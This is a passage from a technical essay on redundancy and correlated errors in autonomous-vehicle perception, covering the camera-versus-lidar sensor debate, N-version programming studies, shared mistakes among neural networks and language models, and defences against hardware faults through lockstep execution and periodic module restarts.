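How much this matters depends on the voter. In Mobileye's two-channel design, radar and lidar belong to the same channel, so the camera can still detect the vehicle independently. If the three sensors vote separately, radar and lidar outvote the camera. Mobileye has developed a radar with finer resolution, which it claims can recognise stationary vehicles under a bridge, according to the trade publication AEE Mobility. The claim does not cover how often the radar and lidar still fail together.

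Different sensors can also fail together because of their position. All the sensors on a car view the road from nearly the same place, so a parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar. Training can also lead to shared errors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe using a powerful lidar to label training data automatically. If that lidar misses an object, the camera network may learn to ignore similar objects, even though they are visible in its images.

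### Musk's objection

Tesla relies on cameras. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that all of the company's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar. Teslarati reports that he thought this was the right solution but accepted that he could be proven wrong. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the extra sensors make a car less safe. Electrek (2025) quotes him as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He argued that this ambiguity increases the risk, and said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety.

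A car moving at speed has to act on one description of the road. If its radar shows an obstacle that isn't there, braking hard can cause a rear-end collision, while ignoring the radar defeats the purpose of having it. Two sensors can also give different positions for the same object, because vibration and heat gradually shift their alignment, and one may place the object in the wrong lane.

Weak sensors, like weak networks, can make a vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose the camera channel is wrong in 0.1% of cases, and radar and lidar are each wrong in 5%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.26% of cases, mostly because radar and lidar outvote a correct camera. A company with very good cameras might therefore do better to spend its money and computing power on improving them.

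Musk gave no figures to show that Tesla's cars had reached this point. Electrek, which is critical of the company, says Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade him to keep the radar. Another developer, Imagry, argues for driving with cameras alone. It told WardsAuto that its system reacts in under 100 milliseconds, compared with 330 for a human at best, but a fast reaction does not help if the camera has missed the obstacle.

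### Settling a disagreement

Removing the radar prevents it from disagreeing with the camera, but the camera still makes the same mistakes. If glare hides a pedestrian, a car with only cameras has no other type of sensor to warn it. Whether the radar is worth keeping depends on whether a voter can act on such warnings without braking unnecessarily too often.

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without one, with all errors independent. The results depend on the rule for braking:

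| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, brake if any does | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Three sensors, brake if at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, neither rule reduces both kinds of error, which supports Musk's point, but a third sensor makes it possible to reduce both. In Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a January 2025 talk, Shashua also notes that unnecessary braking triples if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes.

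Mobileye had published an answer to Musk's question in 2024. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, so the decision amounts to a majority vote. Voting does not work for a lane's position or a steering angle, so Mobileye has a primary system and a fallback system that each predict the lane, and a guardian that checks the primary's prediction. The car uses that prediction if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise.

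This arrangement gives a wrong result only if at least two of the three systems are wrong. For example, the guardian may accept a wrong prediction, or it may correctly reject the prediction but the fallback is also wrong. If the systems err independently and equally often, the combined error rate is the same as for a majority vote.

The rule needs three sensors that cover the same area. An undated Mobileye fact sheet on future consumer cars proposes cameras and radar all around the car but only one lidar, facing forwards. The car would have only two kinds of sensor covering the sides and rear, so it would need another way to settle a disagreement there.

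### What the companies' cars can show

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, combines cameras, radar and lidar. Ten days before Musk's post, its vice president for onboard engineering described lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Musk claimed that Waymo's cars cannot drive on highways because their sensors conflict. Futurism disputed this because Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, though with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers at the time.

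Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts Waymo's cars with Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. The two fleets do not provide a controlled comparison of sensors, because the companies also differ in software, maps and operating rules. Tesla's service also started with only ten cars in June 2025, according to Contrary Research, which is too few for a meaningful comparison of serious accidents. A better test would process one vehicle's recorded sensor data with and without radar and lidar, and compare the errors.

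### Five views of one digit

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested on a small scale whether networks err together less often when their inputs differ. They used 3D-MNIST, a set of digits stored as point clouds, with 10,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. They rotated each digit by five angles and flattened each rotated version into an image. They then trained five networks to recognise the digits, each from a different angle.

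The average error correlation between the networks was 0.24, well below that measured for networks that read the same image. Each network alone recognised between 70% and 82% of the digits. Adding their probabilities raised the accuracy to 82% with two networks, 85% with three and 89% with all five.

The errors were still not independent, as the next table shows. The last column gives the results that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated for independent errors.

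| Networks that are right | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 97% | Almost 100% |
| At least two | 92% | 98% |
| At least three | 82% | 90% |
| At least four | 65% | 63% |
| All five | 39% | 24% |

The first row is the coverage of errors and the last is the certainty. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times as many as if their errors had been independent. At least three were right on 82%, so a strict majority vote would have done no better than the best single network. Adding up the networks' probabilities raised the accuracy to 89%.

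Gottschalk and colleagues also trained the networks together with a penalty for making the same mistakes. The strongest penalty they report lowered the average correlation to 0.15, but four of the five networks then recognised fewer than 40% of the digits, and the combined accuracy fell to 79%.

The low correlation may partly reflect poor views. A digit can be hard to read from one angle and easy from another, so each network makes extra errors of its own. These extra errors lower the correlation without removing the errors that the networks share. The combined 89% was still below the roughly 91% that single networks achieved on flat images of handwritten letters, which the researchers consider a harder task.

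The result only partly applies to vehicles, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. All five inputs were projections of the same point cloud, so they were more alike than a camera image and a radar signal, and real sensors might share fewer errors. But real sensors might also share more errors, because the digit data had no fog, dirt or parked vans to affect every input at once, and the five angles differed far more than the viewpoints of sensors on one car. The networks also only had to name a digit, whereas a vehicle's detectors must find and locate an unknown number of objects.

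A direct answer would require running camera, radar and lidar detectors on the same drives and counting the objects they miss together. Neither Mobileye's formal paper nor Gottschalk and colleagues reports such a measurement, and there may be no published figure for the error correlation between real sensors. Correlation can make shared misses much more common. If two detectors each miss 1% of objects and their errors are independent, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases. With the correlation of 0.24 from the digit experiment, both would miss it in about 0.25% of cases, or 25 times as often.

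## How often different networks make the same mistake

Engineers considered shared errors before anyone ran neural networks in parallel. N-version programming relies on separately written programs failing on different inputs, and two computer scientists tested this assumption in the mid-1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference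 program that had already run on several million test cases.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ would determine how often two or more programs fail on the same input:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails).

For these programs, the formula gives about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

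Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures did not come from students at one university picking up the same habits. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all 323 of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 0.3 inputs in the whole test.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times. Whenever the second failed, the first did too.

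Another fault caused few shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer's precision is limited. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times. Programs with the same mistake therefore don't always fail on the same inputs, so engineers have to count shared failures rather than shared mistakes.

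### The dispute over the experiment

Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the critics made inaccurate statements about what the two researchers had done.

Their original paper had already addressed several likely objections. Professionals might avoid mistakes that students make, but the student with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but the researchers replied that a company would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which are also small. They added that each test represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of operation.

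Other objections are harder to dismiss. The researchers did not require the students to use a particular development method, so an advocate can argue that disciplined teams would have removed more of the shared faults. They also counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong, and 240 of these were intermediate results. Two programs that failed on the same input may have made different mistakes, or may still have made the right launch decision.

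Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that its use where lives are at stake should wait for more evidence. On average, a vote among three of these programs failed 19 times less often than a single program, but it would have failed about 480 times less often if the programs had failed independently.

### Why separate work leads to shared errors

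*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the success of redundant hardware does not carry over directly to software, where failures come from design faults. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why programs written by people who never communicate should still be expected to share failures, assuming only that some inputs are harder than others.

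Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It is low for easy inputs and high for hard ones. If two versions come from separate teams, they fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical version, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

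Suppose a version fails with a probability of 0.01 on 95% of inputs and 0.8 on the other 5%. Its average failure rate is 4.95%. Under independence, two versions would fail together on 0.0495², or 0.25%, of inputs. The actual figure is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 3.2%.

The error correlation is Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], or 0.63. The next table shows how this correlation affects a comparer and a majority voter.

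| Result | If errors were independent | With 5% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions, both wrong | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| Two versions, exactly one wrong | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Three versions, majority wrong | 0.71% | 4.5% |

The majority vote is hardly better than a single version. It cuts the error rate on easy inputs from 1% to 0.03%, but raises it on hard ones from 80% to 90%, because voting increases errors when each version is wrong more than half the time. The comparer does better, but the versions disagree less often than they would if their errors were independent. An engineer who sees few disagreements could mistake this for a sign that the versions are reliable.

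The model also applies to neural networks, because training several networks on the same images from different random starting weights is like drawing several versions from one development process. If the training images include almost no overturned lorries, θ may be close to 1 for an overturned lorry, in which case most of the networks will fail on it even though they were trained separately.

### Versions built by different methods

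Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

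Suppose both methods have the failure rates from the example above, 0.8 on their hardest 5% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the versions fail together on 3.2% of inputs. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate is 1.6%. If they share none, it is 0.09%, about a third of what it would be if the versions failed independently.

The model also gives a reason to mix methods when nobody knows which is better. The square (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so

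E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

A pair with one version built by method A and one by method B fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. It can still fail together more often than two versions built by the better method.

For neural networks, the methods can differ in training data, architecture or sensor. Darkness makes detection harder with a camera but not with a radar, so a camera network and a radar network probably have quite different difficulty functions. Two networks that process the same image may have similar difficulty functions, even if their designs differ.

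### Networks that read the same image

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small image classifiers, using handwritten letters from EMNIST, a public collection, and photographs from CIFAR-10. The networks in a pair could have the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods of setting the starting weights. They trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

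| Training images | Correlation, letters | Average accuracy | Correlation, photographs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both networks | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate for each network | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

The architecture and the starting weights made almost no difference, so the table leaves them out. The result for starting weights agrees with what the Sharkeys reported for their much smaller networks in the 1990s. The result for architecture is weaker evidence, because the two designs differed by only one layer.

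Separate training images lowered the correlation, but that did not mean fewer shared errors. If two networks have the same error rate p, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For the letters, this gives 6.5% with the same training images and 6.4% with separate ones. For the photographs, it gives about 22% with the same images and 26% with separate ones, so the networks with the lower correlation were wrong together more often. The correlation fell mainly because each network made more errors of its own. An engineer choosing by correlation alone would pick the networks trained on separate photographs, although at least one network is right more often when both are trained on the same photographs.

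However, this comparison may be unfair to the networks trained on separate data. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they gave every network half of the available images, and networks with equally large training sets should be about equally accurate. But the networks with shared data were six percentage points more accurate on the photographs, which suggests that they may have seen more images.

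The most useful figure for a comparer is how often the second network is wrong when the first is wrong. If both networks have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, this is p + ρ(1 − p). For the letters, it was about 74% when the networks were trained on the same images and 62% when they were trained on separate ones. If their errors had been independent, it would have been about 10%. The comparer may still detect some of these shared errors, because the two networks can misread the same letter differently.

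Nagao and Machida's driving simulation gives a rough estimate of the correlation between detectors' errors. The first two detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, had a coverage of 0.904 and a certainty of 0.725, so both were wrong in 9.6% of cases and at least one was wrong in 27.5%. If they had equal error rates, each was wrong in about 19% of cases and the correlation was about 0.41. The correlation for missed objects alone is probably higher, because the overall figure also counts false boxes as errors, and these usually come from only one detector.

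### Training networks to err differently

To lower the correlation, Gottschalk and colleagues also trained two letter networks with the penalty from their digit experiment. When one network misread a training letter, for example an O as a Q, the penalty grew with the probability that the other network assigned to Q. A factor λ scaled the penalty.

At λ = 200, the strongest setting, the correlation fell below 0.3, mainly because the networks made many more mistakes. Their average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

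A mild penalty worked better. At λ = 7.5, the correlation was about 0.5 and each network was only slightly less accurate than before. Joint accuracy rose from about 93.5% to almost 94.5%. The researchers define this term in two ways, as the share of images on which at least one network is right and as the accuracy of the summed probabilities. The 93.5% matches the first definition, since both networks were wrong on 6.5% of letters. If that is the definition used, the penalty increased the share of images on which at least one network was right by about one percentage point, but did not necessarily make a voter's output more accurate.

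With five networks, a strong penalty (λ = 100) lowered the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.43. One network stayed at 91% accuracy, while the others fell to between 39% and 73%. At least three of the five were right on only 64% of letters. The good network's errors correlated fairly weakly with those of the others, but the poor networks often failed together. Penalising the correlation directly made it negative in some cases, but improved the results even less.

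### Errors made with confidence

Shared errors are most dangerous when both networks are confident, because then neither a comparer nor a confidence threshold is likely to catch them. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore sorted the test images by the combined entropy of the two networks' outputs and divided them into eight equal groups, from most to least confident.

For networks trained on the same images, the correlation was 1.0 or very close to it in the most confident groups. In the least confident group, it was about 0.45 for letters and between 0.26 and 0.36 for photographs. Networks trained on separate images showed the same pattern.

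The figure of 1.0 depends on very few errors. Each group has 1,250 images, and networks make few mistakes on the easiest ones. If both networks misread the same two images in a group and no others, the correlation is exactly 1. If one of them misreads one more image, it falls to 0.82. The high value recurred across training runs, but every run used the same test images, so the same few images may have produced it each time. Some of those images may also have the wrong label, in which case the test would count an error for each network even though both were right.

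The result therefore gives little information about how common confident shared errors are, but it suggests that when one network is confidently wrong, a second network of the same kind will seldom expose the error. The mild penalty made little difference to this. For the letters, it lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident group, but the correlation stayed at 0.96 or above in the four most confident groups.

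### Five networks against the formula

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained five networks separately on the letters. Each was right on about 91% of them, and the average correlation was 0.67. With independent errors and p = 9%, the probability that at least three of the five are right would be

10 × 0.91³ × 0.09² + 5 × 0.91⁴ × 0.09 + 0.91⁵ = 99.4%.

The measured figure was 92%. The next table gives the full comparison. Its last column applies the formula at p = 9% because the researchers' "theoretical" values for this test, such as 96% for at least three networks, do not follow from the formula.

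| Networks that are right | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 96% | 99.999% |
| At least two | 94% | 99.97% |
| At least three | 92% | 99.4% |
| At least four | 90% | 93.3% |
| All five | 85% | 62.4% |

If the five networks made mistakes independently, a majority vote would cut the error rate from 9% to 0.6%. The vote actually cut it only to 8%. All five networks were wrong on about 4% of the letters, compared with six in a million if their mistakes were independent. Adding up their probabilities did no better than voting, also giving an error rate of 8%.

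The last row shows that all five networks agreed on the right letter much more often than independence predicts. A system that requires unanimity would therefore withhold far fewer decisions than if the networks erred independently. It would output a wrong letter on at most 4% of images, less than half of a single network's 9%, and withhold its decision on at least 11%. Comparing outputs still helped here, although voting on them gained almost nothing.

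### How many votes the networks are worth

A simple formula translates the correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose N variants each err with probability p, and every pair has the error correlation ρ. The share of variants that are wrong varies from input to input, with a variance of

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For M independent variants, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

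M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

M equals N when ρ = 0 and falls to 1 when ρ = 1, because every variant then casts the same vote. For any ρ above zero, M never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many variants the engineer adds.

| Error correlation | 3 variants | 5 variants | 17 variants | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.24 (digits from different angles) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
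| 0.58 (letters, separate training images) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.71 (letters, same training images) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.71, increasing the number of variants from three to seventeen adds less than a fifth of an effective vote but takes almost six times as much computation. Three variants with a correlation of 0.24 give more effective votes than any number of variants at 0.71.

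The formula is only a rough guide. It measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, which does not determine how often a majority is wrong. It also does not measure accuracy, so a set of poor networks with a low correlation can look better than a set of good ones. It is most useful for deciding whether another variant of the same kind is worth adding.

### Shared errors in language models

Researchers have tested for shared errors on a much larger scale in language models than in vehicle perception. Different companies build these models, so the models might seem more independent than networks from one laboratory.

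#### Models from the same family

Vision-language models answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of them from eight families, where a family is a series of related models such as Qwen2.5-VL. On 20,001 questions, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Choosing models from different families therefore lowered the correlation, but most of it remained.

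Of the 136 possible pairs, 15 were within a family, so the average correlation was about 0.55. The formula for effective votes then gives about 1.7 votes for the 17 models. Bugaud reports 2.86 using a different measure, which counts how many separate patterns account for the variation in the models' errors.

The best model scored 86.3%, and a vote that gave more weight to accurate models scored 86.7%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Five of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family, so a wrong answer that all five gave had at least five votes.

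Bugaud then gave each family a single weighted vote. This scored 26% on those questions, up from zero with ordinary voting, but lost 1.5 points on the questions that the best model and the majority had both answered correctly, which made up nearly half of the total. The loss roughly cancelled the gain, probably because weak families now counted for more. Giving strong families extra weight raised the overall score to 87.2%, but did worse than ordinary voting on a set of questions about text in images.

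#### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which is the kind of error a comparer misses. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

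These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not error correlations. At 60%, a comparer would miss three in five of the cases where both models are wrong and detect the other two.

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. This weakens the hope that better variants will also be more independent. However, some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the correct answer, and the test will count this as a shared error.

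#### What a vote loses

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together.

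That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The 15 models averaged about 75%, nearly ten points below the vote, which beat 11 of them. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the weakest models, which were right on fewer than 60% of the questions, counted as much as the strongest. The models also shared errors. If 15 models that are each right 75% of the time erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. Shared errors account for most of the difference between that figure and the vote's actual 84%.

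Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Coverage, the share of questions that at least one model gets right, is a useful limit when there are few models and many possible outputs, but here it is almost uninformative.

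#### Programs written by language models

Language models have also made it easier to repeat the experiment with separately written programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would both fail the same test 1.2 times on average by chance.

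On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, the share was 71.8%. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from difficult tests that most programs fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. These extra joint failures make a majority vote less reliable, whatever their cause.

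On average, a program had a 0.88 probability of passing every test for its problem. A majority vote among three programs raised this to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Changing the prompt made little difference, just as changing the starting weights had made little difference for the image classifiers.

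The pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the strongest pair.

In this test, stronger models were less likely to fail on the same inputs, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Both results can be true, because strong models may fail on different inputs and still give the same wrong answer when they fail together. The tasks also differ, since a multiple-choice question has only a few possible wrong answers.

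Nogueira and colleagues then examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they used only overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. As with the cosines in 1986, programs with the same fault failed on different tests. Likewise, two networks may miss pedestrians in different pictures from one set of road images, and so seem to err independently, but still share a weakness that makes them fail together when conditions change.

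## Whether hardware faults and attacks hit one network or all

The shared errors measured so far come from what networks learn. Perception can also fail because a chip malfunctions or someone attacks the vehicle. In those cases, whether a second network helps depends on whether the same fault or attack affects it too.

A random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in a weight, usually affects one copy of a network, so even an identical copy on separate hardware can reveal it. A flaw learned in training is present in every identical copy, so comparing them does not reveal it. An attacker can search for an image that fools all the variants, or tamper with training data the variants share.

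| Cause | Identical copy on separate hardware | Differently trained variant | Restart with the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in one copy | Reveals a wrong output | Usually reveals it | Repairs the weight |
| Flaw learned in training | No help | Sometimes reveals it | No help |
| Image altered by an attacker | No help | Sometimes reveals it | No help |
| Tampered training data | No help | May reveal it if trained on other data | No help |

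### What a flipped bit does

Computers often store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for a power of two that sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last of the digit bits changes it by about 0.00000006, which has no practical effect. Flipping the highest scale bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can be so large that the other numbers in the calculation no longer affect the result.

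In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues attribute such temporary faults to radiation and very low circuit voltage. Some memory corrects flipped bits automatically, but it costs more and does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Baek and colleagues measured the accuracy of two object detectors after setting some of their values to zero. They zeroed values either in the kernels, the small blocks of weights that a network slides across an image, or in the feature maps, the intermediate results that the kernels produce. SSD-MobileNet, a compact detector, normally had an accuracy of 67.5%. An error rate of 10% in the feature maps lowered this to about 62%, while the same rate in the kernels lowered it to zero. SSD-VGG, a larger detector, stayed at about 77% in both tests. The researchers suggest that its many extra weights act as redundancy. A large single network may therefore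 tolerate some hardware faults better than a small variant.

### Running identical copies in lockstep

The simplest check for a temporary fault is to run the network twice on the same image. If the outputs differ, one of the runs had a fault. Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* that this halves the speed and doubles the energy use. The check also misses permanent defects, because a bit stuck at one value affects both runs in the same way.

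Lockstep execution runs identical copies on separate processors and compares their results at each step, which avoids both the delay and the blind spot. Since the copies should produce exactly the same numbers, any difference indicates a fault. Unlike a voter comparing different variants, this voter doesn't need a threshold for how much two boxes must overlap or how close two steering angles must be.

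Keeping the copies in step takes some work. In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) suspect that two similar networks will not always finish at exactly the same time, and their preliminary measurements may support this. The processors also have to add numbers in the same order, because rounding can otherwise produce small differences between healthy copies.

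*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes how four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran in step and voted out any that disagreed, while a fifth served as an independent backup. The four ran the same software, so a programming mistake could have affected all of them. A different company wrote the fifth computer's software.

### Cheaper protection against hardware faults

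Full duplication takes a lot of resources, so Baek and colleagues duplicate only the most important kernels. They rank kernels by the total size of their weights, by their estimated effect on the network's error, or by the entropy of their feature maps, treating low entropy as a sign of vulnerability. The network can then average each kernel with its duplicate before processing the image, which protects only the weights. Alternatively, it can process the image with both and average the two feature maps, which also reduces errors in the feature maps but takes more computation and memory.

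Averaging copies of a weight reduces the error caused by a fault but does not remove it. If a fault turns a weight of 0.4 into zero, averaging it with an intact duplicate gives 0.2. If a flipped bit turns the weight into 10³⁸, the average is still enormous. Baek and colleagues considered only values that drop to zero, so their method would need another way of combining the copies to withstand the worst flipped bits.

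Reviriego and colleagues use a small second classifier that checks the main network's class scores, not the image, for patterns that hardware faults tend to leave. To train it, they flipped random bits in the weights of two large models, the image classifier CLIP and the language model BERT, and recorded the scores with and without faults. The second classifier detected more than 95% of the errors using a tiny fraction of the main model's computation.

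When the system raises an alarm, it runs the main model again. A temporary fault will have disappeared by then. If the alarm recurs, the system ignores it, assuming that the model has simply misclassified the input. This is reasonable for a hardware check, but an engineer who also wants to catch perception errors might treat the second alarm as a reason to withhold the decision.

### Restarting variants before too many fail

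A fault can also stay in memory. If an attacker or a series of faults damages one variant after another, the healthy majority eventually disappears. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed restarting the variants regularly to prevent this.

A module here means a variant and its supporting software. A healthy module makes only its usual errors. A compromised module still produces outputs but makes more errors, and a non-functional module produces no outputs. The voter can detect that a module has stopped but not that it is compromised, so the voting rules described earlier depend only on how many modules are still producing outputs. With two or three modules, two must agree, and with one, the voter accepts its output unchecked.

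The system restarts a module as soon as it stops responding. It also restarts one randomly chosen module at regular intervals, even if it seems healthy, because an attacker may keep a compromised module responding on time to avoid detection. A restart reloads the module from protected memory and can replace its network with a different one. Reloading the same weights repairs a flipped bit but does not correct errors the network learned in training.

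#### The traffic-sign calculation

Wen and colleagues trained three classifiers on German traffic signs and then changed one weight in the first layer of each to imitate a fault or an attack.

| Network | Accuracy when healthy | Accuracy when compromised |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.0% | 75.5% |
| ResNet50 | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| LeNet | 93.0% | 75.1% |

The researchers chose the changes so that the three compromised networks would have similar accuracy, so the results do not show how harmful a typical fault is. The average error rate was p = 6.3% for the healthy networks and 24.0% for the compromised ones. The healthy networks' errors overlapped by α = 0.37. Here, α is the number of images that both networks in a pair misread, divided by the number that the less accurate one misread.

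The researchers assumed that it takes 1,523 seconds on average for a module to become compromised and the same again for it to stop working, while a restart takes half a second. The figure of 1,523 seconds comes from earlier work on self-driving cars, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such times are hard to estimate. The half second is their own estimate. They then calculated

expected reliability = Σ (share of time in a state × reliability in that state),

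where a state is a combination of healthy, compromised and non-functional modules. Without regular restarts, a single module is compromised for about half of the time. Its reliability is therefore midway between 93.7% and 76.0%, or 84.8%.

| System | Restarts only after a module stops | Regular restarts every 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One variant | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two variants | 94.4% | 96.7% |
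| Three variants | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Regular restarts helped every system. A single variant with restarts did better than three without. Restarting more often helped further, but the time each restart took made little difference. The benefit became marginal when healthy networks were wrong more than about 20% of the time, because a restart could then only bring back a network that was already poor.

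The figures for three variants are probably too high. In the researchers' calculation, three compromised modules are 92.7% reliable, but two healthy modules and one compromised one are only 88.2% reliable. The cause appears to be an extra factor of p in one formula. If each pair of healthy variants is wrong together with probability αp and all three with probability α²p, a majority vote fails with probability

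3αp − 2α²p = 5.3%.

This gives a reliability of 94.7% for three healthy modules, not the 98.9% that Wen and colleagues report. The same correction lowers the reliability of three compromised modules to about 80%, and overall system reliability without regular restarts from 90.3% to about 86%. The two-variant results do not use this formula, so the correction strengthens the finding that two variants do better than three.

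#### When two variants do better than three

That finding depends on what counts as an error, and Wen and colleagues do not count a skipped decision as one. With their error rate and overlap, two healthy variants are both right on 89.7% of images, both wrong on 2.3%, and disagree on 7.9%. A majority of three is right on about 94.7%. Two variants therefore let through fewer wrong outputs than three, as they did when errors were independent, but three produce more correct ones.

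Two variants are better when the vehicle can safely skip a decision, and three are better when it needs an output. In the earlier driving simulation by Wen and colleagues, the car kept its speed whenever the voter gave no output. One damaged detector led to crashes with two variants but not with three.

#### Restarts in the driving simulator

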